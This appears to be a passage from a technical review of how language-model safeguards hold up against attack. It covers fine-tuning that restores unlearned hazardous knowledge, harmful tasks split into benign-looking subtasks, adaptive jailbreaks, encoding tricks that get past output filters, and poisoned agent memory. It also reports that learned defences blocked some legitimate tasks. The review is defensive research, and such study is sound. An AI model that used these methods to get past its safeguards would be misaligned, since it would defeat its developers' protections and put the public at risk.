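| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 0.09 |

Rerouting and RMU both score 26% before any attack. Text attacks barely changed rerouting's score but raised RMU's by 8 points, so rerouting is the better choice if users can only enter text. RMU does better under tampering. The best tampering attack recovered 31 of the 44 points that RMU had removed, compared with 40 of 44 for rerouting.

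Neither result would reassure someone who publishes weights, but the reversal shows that the method that best resists prompt attacks may not be the one that best resists fine-tuning. A ranking from tests with one kind of access is therefore weak evidence of the ranking with the other.

Part of the reversal may come from how the developers applied each method. Following the original papers, Che and colleagues used low-rank adapters for rerouting, ELM and gradient difference, and changed the weights directly for the other five. Tampering brought the three adapter methods back to between 66% and 71%, and the other five to 65% or less. The groups are only one point apart at their closest, so this is only a hint, but the comparison of losses doesn't separate the effect of each method from how it was applied.

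ELM's row shows the clearest case of suppression. The model appeared so ignorant that it scored below chance, but tampering then fully restored its accuracy. Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean had led to the same conclusion.

The tampering also took very little effort. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 texts raised biology accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR was the exception, but its resistance to fine-tuning has little practical value because the model could hardly write. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

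These results also matter for models that stay on a company's servers. On 64 of the 65 saved models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five text attacks. It also matched or beat an unpublished text attack on 60 of the 65. The UK AI Security Institute supplied that attack, and most of the team could not see it. Fine-tuning is therefore a good but imperfect indicator of how much knowledge an unknown prompt might recover.

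Running more text attacks of the usual kind would be less informative. Across the 65 models, the text attacks' success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so when one attack failed, the others were likely to fail too. This may help explain why six automated attacks all missed weaknesses that people found within half an hour.

The pattern was similar for refusals. Che and colleagues attacked nine released versions of Llama 3 8B, including one with circuit breakers and one with latent adversarial training. Attacks overcame the refusals of every safety-trained version, and the most effective were fine-tuning and a commercial multi-turn attack.

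### Twenty-one models under nine tampering attacks

*TamperBench* is the broadest shared test of how much hardening helps someone who publishes a model. It covers 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including several hardened versions of Llama 3 8B released by the original researchers. It tests models that refuse, so it doesn't evaluate unlearning. Among adversarial methods, it includes latent adversarial training but not CAT, which shifts only embeddings.

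Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless text alone, and the ninth alters its embeddings. A fine-tuning attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings, and earlier papers on defences often tried only a few settings. *TamperBench* therefore runs 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack and keeps the most harmful result. The embedding attack runs with fixed settings because it takes seven to eight times as much computation.

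Harm is measured by the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the model complies and its answer is specific and convincing. A trial counts only if the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro has fallen by no more than 10% relative to the untampered model. Without this limit, the search favours attacks that badly damage the model. One hardened Llama, ReFAT, went from 40% on MMLU-Pro to zero while its harm score rose, and such a model would be of little use to an attacker. The limit is rough because the exam has only 140 questions, so for a model that scores 44%, a 10% loss is about six questions.

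In the first version of the paper, the worst harm score was above 0.68 for all 21 models. In the revised version, which used many more harmful examples for fine-tuning, it was above 0.74 for all 21.

After malicious tampering, ordinary Llama 3 8B refused about 10% of harmful requests. The versions with circuit breakers and with latent adversarial training refused between about 9% and 13%, so by this measure little of their added protection remained. Refusal rates alone could understate the protection from circuit breakers, which are supposed to make the model produce nonsense when refusal fails. But nonsense gets a low harm score, and the circuit-breaker model's worst score was high, so the circuit breakers were no longer working.

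Some defences look better on average than in the worst case. In the first version, the contrastive method of Simko and colleagues lowered the average harm score over the malicious attacks by 0.25, from 0.77 for ordinary Llama 3 8B, but lowered the worst score by only 0.01. The worst score is the relevant one for an attacker who tries every method, since the average describes someone who tries one and gives up. The average advantage also shrank in the revised tests, where one judge gave the contrastive model 0.70 and ordinary Llama 0.76. The two versions may not have used the same judge for these figures, but the harsher attacks probably explain at least part of the change.

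TAR was again the hardest to tamper with. Its average was 0.41 with the same judge, and it refused 38% of harmful requests after tampering. It was also the most damaged before any attack, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with at least 40% for the other released defences. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most did not, since using a judge that read the full replies raised the score only to 24%.

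A low harm score can also mean that a model isn't able to do much harm. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average score of 0.76 and the largest 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smallest model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to raise harm scores, with little loss of ability. A business that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it.

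The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is surprising because Schwinn and Geisler had broken circuit breakers every time with the same kind of attack. The gap may be partly due to differences in judging, since they counted any harmful reply, while StrongREJECT scores also depend on how specific and convincing the reply is. The fixed settings may also have weakened the attack.

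*TamperBench* evaluates a model before and after an attack. Another framework, *TamperTest*, tracks safety and capability throughout fine-tuning and combines them in a single measure, which should distinguish a defence that fails immediately from one that fails gradually.

### Keeping the material out of training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can remove dangerous texts from the training data beforehand. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens.

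The developers first had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms, which takes little computation because it only matches strings. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. The strict version of the filter removed all the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and returned the harmless ones, which roughly halved the number removed in that phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability on other subjects.

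O'Brien and colleagues then hardened the unfiltered model in two ways, with circuit breakers alone and with circuit breakers plus latent adversarial training. They gave all the models the same fine-tuning on the biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still had little of the dangerous knowledge afterward, and the researchers report that they were more than ten times as resistant as either hardened model. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models unchanged.

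Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, far above the 25% usually taken as chance, so the raw scores are unreliable. The evaluation therefore excluded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A second test scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

This casts some doubt on other results in which fine-tuning raised a WMDP score. A model whose score rises from 26% back to 40% may have recovered some biology knowledge or only the tendency to pick long answers. That tendency can't fully explain the 57% for RMU and 66% for rerouting in the tests by Che and colleagues, but it could fully explain TAR's 36%.

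Withstanding 10,000 steps is a large improvement over the single step that undid most unlearning methods. But the whole attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which many people could afford, and the experiment doesn't show how much more training would defeat the defence. The figure also comes from the people who built the models. *TamperBench* cites a review of earlier defences that were said to withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best withstood only several hundred.

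Resistance also depends on what the attacker has to achieve. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed very little fine-tuning to predict the text of medical papers well. Learning a field's vocabulary and style is much easier than learning enough facts to pass an exam on it, so both results can be right.

Filtering isn't a direct substitute for the three hardening methods. The developer has to decide on it before pretraining, the most expensive stage, whereas Zou and colleagues could install circuit breakers in about 20 minutes on one GPU. Filtering also shares unlearning's main limit, which is that it targets knowledge rather than behaviour, and a model can write a threatening letter without having read any particular document.

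Filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breakers against prompt-based attacks. It did better against an automated prompt search but worse when the prompt contained 16 worked questions from the field. A model that was never trained on the material can still learn something from examples in the prompt, while circuit breakers can disrupt the reply even when those examples are present.

### What combinations add

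A filtered model can also read dangerous text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. When the researchers added circuit breakers, the models failed to answer correctly even though the prompt contained the answer.

That ability to use a supplied text may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can find the right paper and paste it into a prompt can also read it. For a hosted model, it could even be an advantage, because the provider could connect a database of sensitive papers for approved researchers and give everyone else only the model, which lacks that knowledge.

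The combination also did better than filtering alone when the prompt contained worked examples and when the attacker altered the model's activations. Adding circuit breakers had little or no effect on resistance to fine-tuning. The two methods complement each other mainly because they fail against different attacks, but an attacker can exploit both weaknesses by combining attacks. None of the models, with or without circuit breakers, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

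Adding another layer doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues expected a filtered model to be even safer if it also learned false biology, so they had a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that even the false texts taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

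The evidence on adding latent adversarial training to other methods is mixed. Adding it to circuit breakers made little difference overall, though it helped somewhat against some text attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that adding it to RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on dangerous questions and slowed relearning. But in tests on Llama 3 8B, Che and colleagues found that it made RMU worse without an attack, under text attacks and under tampering, by 5 to 7 points each time.

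The different models may be responsible, or the reason may be that a single saved version was chosen by its unlearning score. That score also rises with general ability, so it can favour a version with milder unlearning. Stephen Casper, who worked on both of the original latent adversarial training papers and on this later test, says in a talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, that the method helped but did not solve the problem in the way he had hoped.

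### Which rankings hold

The ranking of attacks by strength varies less across tests than the ranking of defences. In the tests by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered more unlearned knowledge than prompts did for every unlearning method, and in *TamperBench* it undid refusals in all the hardened models. In both studies, TAR ranked first for resistance to fine-tuning and at or near the bottom for usefulness.

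Models that never had the knowledge resisted fine-tuning best. This was true of the large filtered models for biology and of the small models that Lee and colleagues trained without Korean or without multiplication and division. UNDO, their method of damaging and then repairing an unlearned model, came close only by repeating much of the original training. In these studies, no quick edit to a finished model did as well while leaving the model useful.

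Whether circuit breakers or latent adversarial training resists better depends on the attack. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the two did about equally well against automated attacks, but human attackers got past latent adversarial training much more often. In the tests of Distributional Adversarial Training by Hu and colleagues, randomly scrambled text often got past circuit breakers but never past latent adversarial training, while prompts from a diffusion model nearly always got past both. After malicious fine-tuning, models trained with either method rarely refused, and at about the same rate.

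## The argument that hardening before release cannot cover unforeseen threats

Every comparison so far has used attacks, kinds of access and harms that researchers had already thought of. People will keep trying new ways to attack or misuse a model for years after its release. The term "unforeseen threats" covers four different situations, and a method that helps in one may be useless in another.

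### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

The mildest case is a new instance of a known attack. GCG, an automated prompt search, finds a different string of tokens each time it runs, so a developer who has trained against GCG hasn't seen the string an attacker will use next month. A new kind of attack works on a different principle from the attacks the developer tested, such as a multi-turn jailbreak when the tests covered only single messages. A new form of access gives the attacker a power that the threat model left out, for example when a company that sold only a chat service lets customers fine-tune the model, or when someone steals the weights. A new kind of harm may need no clever attack, because the developer never trained the model to withhold that help.

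The table shows what each method's design promises in each case.

| | Unlearning | Circuit breakers | Continuous adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known attack | Yes, if the question is on the topic | Yes, if the answer resembles those in training | Yes, if it acts like a shift within the limit |
| New kind of attack | Yes, if the knowledge is gone | Yes, if the answer still produces similar activations | Little, unless the training requests are varied |
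| New form of access | Only if the knowledge is gone | Some, against altered embeddings or activations | Some, against altered embeddings or activations |
| New kind of harm | Only if it needs the same knowledge | Only if it resembles a listed harm | Little, except for untargeted latent training |

All three methods do fairly well against new instances of known attacks, as their results against GCG showed, but even this protection can be incomplete. Casper and colleagues cite earlier work in which text classifiers stayed somewhat vulnerable to the attack method used to generate their training examples.

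Circuit breakers are trained without any attacks, so in theory they should work against new kinds, but people typing into a chat window still succeeded on about half of the requests. Unlearning held up better against people, but Łucki and colleagues found universal prefixes, fixed strings placed before a question, that recover unlearned knowledge. Continuous adversarial training gives the least reason to expect protection against new kinds of attack, because it trains on small shifts in the embeddings, and a small shift doesn't turn a request into a reworded one.

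New kinds of access to a model are harder to withstand. Łucki and colleagues restored unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on unrelated information, so an attacker who can fine-tune the model doesn't need texts on the dangerous subject. Zou and colleagues extended circuit breakers to images and function calls by adding training examples of each, so even a smaller change in access, such as adding one of these features after release, may require the developer to harden the model again.

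Unlearning has an unusual advantage against new harms because a forget set covers a topic, whatever the knowledge might be used for. A model that has truly lost its knowledge of virology can't help with a misuse of virology that nobody had imagined. This advantage doesn't extend to other topics. Circuit breakers gave some protection against harms they hadn't been trained on, mostly in categories similar to those used in training.

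### Four premises and what they support

The case against relying on hardening alone can be set out in four premises:

1. Hardening needs a finite specification, such as a list of topics, answers or requests and a limit on how far they may vary.
2. Protection weakens as a threat moves away from that specification.
3. Attackers choose their moves after seeing the defence.
4. The released weights stay fixed while attackers go on learning.

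If all four premises are true, attackers will look for threats far from the specification, they can take as long as they like, and the model won't change in the meantime. Testing before release can't rule out such threats, because the tests also cover only what somebody foresaw. Hardening alone therefore gives no good grounds for confidence on release day that the model will resist whatever people try.

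The four premises don support the stronger claim that robust hardening is impossible and that every useful model therefore has a weakness attackers can find. The premises concern what a developer can know, and a model might withstand every attack for ten years without its developer having had grounds to expect it. They also don't imply that hardening is pointless, since a defence that stops most attempts can be worth having.

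### Harm made of harmless parts

Zou and colleagues argue that a developer only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than foresee every input. If a finite specification covered every dangerous output, and the method blocked all of them however they were prompted, new kinds of attack wouldn't matter.

The trouble is that people can assemble a harmful result from outputs that belong on no such list. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. Their main example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Taken separately, the functions in such a program can be ordinary code, and a user can ask for them in unconnected conversations. In their notation, a harmful text is

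$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n),$$

where the $e_i$ are harmless pieces and $S$ is the structure that joins them. A defence that acts on one reply at a time meets only one $e_i$, and $S$ may exist only in the user's head.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how well splitting a harmful task into subtasks works against agents with access to databases, file storage and messaging. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including financial crime and tampering with audit records. They began with 101 hand-written templates, each a graph of interdependent steps in which no single step achieves the goal. GPT-4o then split each task into about six subtasks on average. It was given only the task and a description of the environment, as a real attacker would be.

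Kothamasu and colleagues showed the subtasks one at a time to three safety classifiers that had not been used to build the benchmark, and the classifiers judged about 97% of the subtasks benign. Leading agents refused most of the complete tasks but far fewer of the subtasks, and they often achieved the harmful goal by carrying out the subtasks. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers likewise split a cyberattack into phases and subtasks for the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

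DecompBench doesn't include models hardened by any of the three methods, but there is little reason to expect circuit breakers or adversarial training to do better. Both are designed to leave harmless requests alone, and a model that refused these subtasks would also refuse the ordinary office work they resemble. Unlearning is more useful when the harm depends on rare knowledge, because at least one of the subtasks must then involve that knowledge.

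Mosaic prompts have limits too. Glukhov and colleagues note that the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and that very small pieces are worthless. For example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret, because the user must already know the secret to ask for the right letters. But DecompBench used GPT-4o to split requests into pieces, which shows that attackers needn't work out the split themselves.

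Listing outputs is therefore an improvement on listing attacks, but it fails against harms that arise only when someone combines several outputs. To catch those, the developer would have to judge what a user is doing across many conversations, which a model's weights do not record.

### Knowledge the model doesn't have

Another objection is that no prompt can draw out knowledge a model lacks. If the knowledge really is absent, this also applies to attacks nobody has invented yet, so the developer doesn't have to foresee them.

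Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, answer that the attacker can put the knowledge back through the prompt. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ the questions about the removed subject. They argue that an attacker can find a context for which

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{context} + \hat{X}),$$

so the unlearned model answers much as the original did.

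Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly but has to keep "cat", as well as "big" and "striped", which the model also needs for zebras. A user can then reintroduce the concept by describing a big striped cat. The same would happen with a model that had never been trained on text about tigers, so even flawless unlearning wouldn't prevent it.

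*UnUnlearning* argues from examples, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed the effect in practice when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The user already has the text, so the model adds the ability to reason about it. That ability is likely to matter more as models improve, since a better reasoner needs fewer facts to start from. An agent that can search the web might also find the paper on its own.

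Shumailov and colleagues consider teaching a model that certain subjects are off limits, so that it declines even when a user supplies the facts. The developer still has to foresee the harmful uses, so the same objection applies. Refusals can also reveal information. If a model declines to discuss one chemical recipe but not another, the user learns which is worth pursuing.

Removing knowledge from a model protects against attacks nobody foresaw, as long as the harm depends on that knowledge, the user can't provide it and the model can't work it out. The developer still has to foresee which knowledge will be dangerous. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't be a comprehensive solution for dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

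### Training without naming the failure

Latent adversarial training challenges the first premise more directly. Casper and colleagues' untargeted version needs no examples of failures, yet it made image classifiers more resistant to types of attack not used in training.

The method still depends on the developer's choice of which layer to attack and how large the shifts can be. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and comparing the trained models' performance on clean data and under attack. A developer worried about an unknown failure has no examples of it to use in that comparison. The developer could instead follow Casper and colleagues' rule of thumb for language models, which is to attack a fairly early layer, but they also report that latent training was less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training.

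Their results also suggest that the second premise is too mild in places, because hardening can be harmful, as well as less effective, outside its specification. Some of the training they tested made models more vulnerable to new attacks, and some entrenched hidden triggers.

In other cases, protection extends further than the premise suggests. On Llama 3 8B, continuous adversarial training stopped most human-written jailbreaks, which were not used in training, but not PAIR's reworded requests. It would have been hard to predict which of the two attacks would succeed, because nobody can measure in advance how much a new attack differs from the training examples. I think the premise describes a tendency with many exceptions.

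 That is enough for the argument, which needs only that protection gives out somewhere and that the developer can't tell where.

### Attackers who move after the defender

Image classifiers provide the longest record of what happens when attackers can study a defence. Researchers showed in 2013 and 2014 that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier. Others then published a long series of defences, but variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) cites a verdict of "limited progress" after a decade of work and thousands of papers. It also reports that people publicly broke rerouting within hours of its release.

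Adversarial training is the one important exception in this record. When it searched for the worst-case change during training, it gave meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of change the search covered. Continuous and latent adversarial training use the same kind of search, so this precedent partly supports them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks on language models succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defences. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Only three change the model's weights: circuit breakers, and two methods of training against prompt injection called StruQ and MetaSecAlign. None of the 12 uses unlearning or continuous adversarial training, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to those methods. The paper also groups circuit breakers with defences trained on existing attacks.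 Zou and colleagues used no such attacks in training, so overfitting to known attacks can't explain why circuit breakers failed.

Testing is also harder for language models than it was for image classifiers. Automated attacks on image classifiers take little compute and work so reliably that withstanding them is meaningful evidence of robustness. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often do better, so an automated attack's failure to break a model isn't strong evidence that the model is robust.

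Attackers can adapt without seeing the weights. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi et al., 2026) tested attacks limited to sending prompts and reading replies. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent on HarmBench requests for an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without the filter Llama Guard 3.

| Attack | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts prepared in advance | 25.6 | 8.2 |
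| X-Teaming (adapts to replies) | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (adapts to replies) | 98.0 | 97.9 |

The filter stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks when the prompts were fixed, a fifth under X-Teaming and almost none under AutoDAN-Turbo. This is evidence about a fixed filter, not hardened weights. The choice of model mattered much more. With no filter, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30.3% of the time against GLM-5.2 and 19.4% against Kimi K3. Something in those models' weights evidently helps, though the experiment doesn't identify which part of their training is responsible.

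Le and colleagues describe the imbalance in the fourth premise: an attacker learns from every failed attempt, while a fixed defence does not change in response to attacks. The premise is true of a model that people have downloaded, because attackers will still be able to use next year's tools on it. A company that hosts its model can change it, so the premise holds for a hosted model only if the company leaves it unchanged.

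### What the formal results prove

Several papers prove theorems that are easy to mistake for the stronger claim, that robust hardening is impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and a prompt changes that weight. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$, the odds of the bad component start at about 1 to 1,000, are even after three sentences, and reach 100 to 1 after five.

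Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. The constant $\beta$ is a lower limit on how strongly each sentence typical of $P_-$ shifts the odds, on a logarithmic scale, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining gap in behaviour. For Llama models they estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 5, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. Training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

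They tried this on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, with a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable standing in for $P_-$. When prompted with text from the copy, the chat model became disagreeable after about three sentences, as the theory predicted.

The theorem shows that making a behaviour rare doesn't put it out of reach, which is a problem for refusal training. But it assumes that the bad component exists, stays distinguishable from the good one, and keeps behaving badly after every prompt. If unlearning had removed a set of facts, no component would state them reliably. If circuit breakers worked after every prompt, no component would keep producing harmful text. Whether a hardened model meets these assumptions has to be tested experimentally. The theorem also scores behaviour one sentence at a time, and a disagreeable sentence is much easier to produce than a correct laboratory procedure.

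Glukhov and colleagues prove two results about censorship, by which they mean checking a model's inputs or outputs and replacing the forbidden ones. One rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. A perfect detector of malicious code therefore can't exist. But the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and imperfect malware detectors are still useful.

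The other result concerns filters that check only the model's output. Suppose such a filter permits some strings and forbids others. A user could tell the model to write a permitted string in place of a forbidden one. The filter can't detect whether such a code is in use, so to be safe it must block the permitted string too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted string, so the filter must permit either everything or nothing.

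The proof requires a model that can produce the forbidden content and encode it on request, so it does not apply to a model that lacks the knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues also exclude defences that use internal representations, as circuit breakers do, though they doubt that anyone could guarantee such a defence would work consistently.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, distinguish making an output less likely from making it impossible. They call training support-preserving if every output that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and training multiplies that answer's weight by 0.001 and leaves the weights of all other answers unchanged. The probability of the harmful answer falls to about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, and no further reweighting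 of this kind will bring it to zero. Someone who asked 4,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting the answer at least once.

Taken literally, though, the condition covers nearly every language model, because the usual final step gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability. A model trained only on nursery rhymes could in principle print a working recipe for a toxin, but nobody would call it dangerous. The danger depends on how likely harmful output is and whether a prompt can make it more likely. Dutt and colleagues put filters around existing models and found that harmful output fell as they increased the filtering, then levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining output they counted as harmful may have been harmless.

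*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves limits on wrappers (defences placed around a model) and states that its theorems don't cover training-time alignment. It also warns against concluding that defence is futile. A proof that robust hardening is impossible would have to assume that the model stays useful, because a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak.

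## Adapting defences after release, and when that fails

Peng and colleagues propose that a company hosting its own model should adapt its defences after release, instead of trying to build a model that withstands every jailbreak. In their approach, called rapid response, the company watches for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of one, tries to block the whole family it belongs to.

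### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues defend the main model with a filter that checks each prompt before the model answers. They assume the company can recognise a harmful reply afterwards, but not quickly enough to stop it, so the first people to use a new jailbreak succeed.

Once the company has found an example, another language model summarises the trick behind it and tries 1,000 times to write prompts that use the same trick to request other harmful things. Many of these attempts fail to copy the trick properly. The company then fine-tunes the filter on the generated prompts and an equal number of harmless ones, and sets the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as often as before.

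Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, has six attack strategies, including PAIR's reworded prompts, conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually, and requests written in code. The researchers ran them against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, each behind Meta's filter Llama Guard 2. They tested every strategy both in a familiar version with new harmful requests and in an altered version the filter hadn't seen, such as one using a different code.

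Given one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned filter cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on familiar versions and more than 15 on altered ones. An attack that used to work 48% of the time would then work less than 0.2% of the time, or less than 3.2% if altered. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching patterns, also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse on altered ones.

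Much of the improvement came from the generated prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned the filter on the observed examples alone, the average success rate over both versions was 12%. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, it was about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the prompts also helped, though less consistently.

All five methods that Peng and colleagues tried made the system refuse more harmless WildChat requests. Fine-tuning the filter caused the smallest increase, but the comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning because its harmless training examples also came from WildChat, which the original filter had probably not been trained on.

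The altered attacks are also a limited test, because the researchers chose them in advance instead of adapting them to the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might design attacks to evade it.

### When a fast response is fast enough

Rapid response depends on three conditions: the company has to notice the attack, it has to fix the filter quickly, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. A simple calculation shows how they interact. Suppose an attacker gets $a$ useful answers a day, the company takes $d$ days to notice and $r$ days to respond, and the harm requires $n$ answers. The response comes in time if

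$$a(d+r) < n.$$

A hypothetical criminal needs 200 useful answers from a model over the course of a long intrusion into a company's network, and his jailbreak gets him 20 a day. If the provider notices after two days and updates its filter a day later, he has 60 answers and an unfinished job. He might then alter the jailbreak. If the updated filter still cuts his success by a factor of 15, he gets about 1.3 answers a day and needs another 105 days for the remaining 140, which gives the provider time to notice the altered version and update the filter again.

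If someone working on a biological weapon lacks one piece of information, then $n = 1$, and even an immediate response would be too late, because the provider learns of the jailbreak from a harmful reply it has already sent. The update protects only against later attempts to use the same jailbreak.

The provider may be lucky in the second case if somebody else finds the jailbreak first. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works better if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning, and if attackers tend to try them on minor requests before dangerous ones. A provider can encourage well-meaning people to look for jailbreaks by paying for reports, but has little control over which requests attackers try first.

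### Learning from live traffic

RapidResponseBench supplies the defence with example attacks, so it doesn't test whether a company would notice an attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also looks for new threats. The security company Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model.

For new jailbreak techniques, Sangfor's staff collect examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. New kinds of harm are harder to spot because the requests may be in ordinary language. The system therefore gives each conversation $x$ a novelty score,

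$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x_i))\big),$$

where $\phi$ turns a conversation into a vector and the $x_i$ are its ten nearest training examples. If their cosine similarity to the new conversation averages 0.9, the score is 0.1. At an average of 0.4, the score is 0.6. The system groups similar high-scoring conversations and sends a group to human reviewers once it contains at least 30.

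After reviewers confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new category of harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject, so the guard model can't succeed by blocking everything about it. For instance, a guard model that has to block help with running a gambling operation also trains on requests for material that discourages gambling.

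Ming and colleagues report that the guard model adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. This is good evidence that a company can keep up with threats that recur. But the automatic search needs 30 similar conversations, so it would probably miss one person who asks one dangerous question.

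*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that also searches periodically for new jailbreak research and adds it to a store of known techniques. This should shorten the delay in responding to published attacks, but the filter can't find attacks that their inventors keep secret.

In Self-Evolving Defense, Le and colleagues adapt the prompt and leave every model's weights unchanged. After an agent finishes a task, a judge model checks the full record for harmful actions. If it finds any, a language model turns the failure into a written rule that describes what to look for and how to respond. The language model also places related rules under more general ones. Before each new task, the system adds up to three relevant rules to the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them.

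The table gives success rates, in per cent, on HarmBench requests for two attacks that adapt to the agent's replies. The fourth column shows the rates under the best of four existing defences that don't learn from the attacks.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Best existing defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
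| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The improvement over existing defences is very large on DeepSeek but only 2 to 3 points on Kimi K3. Generalising from failures also mattered. On DeepSeek, just showing the agent past failures cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate to 42.3%, turning them into rules lowered it to 28.1%, and grouping the rules lowered it to 17.8%.

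The defence starts with no rules and learns only from attacks that succeed. In a run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10, compared with 98 without a defence. Those 10 include the earliest requests, when the defence had no rules yet. The successful attacks took a median of 11.5 rounds instead of 3. Le and colleagues suggest starting with rules learned from earlier attacks, which would help only if the new attacks resemble the old ones.

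Learning from failures can also make an agent too cautious. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, an agent misuse benchmark, DeepSeek's score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Some legitimate tasks contained a step that would be harmful by itself, so the judge counted them as failures, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks. Le and colleagues also cite work in which attackers planted false experiences in the memory of agents that learn this way. A defence that learns from its users therefore needs protection against users who deliberately mislead it.

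### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic, a large developer, combines these approaches. Its later description of the Claude Fable 5 model lists classifiers (filters on requests and replies), access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. It doesn't mention filtered training data or name any of the three hardening methods, though safety training could include one of them.

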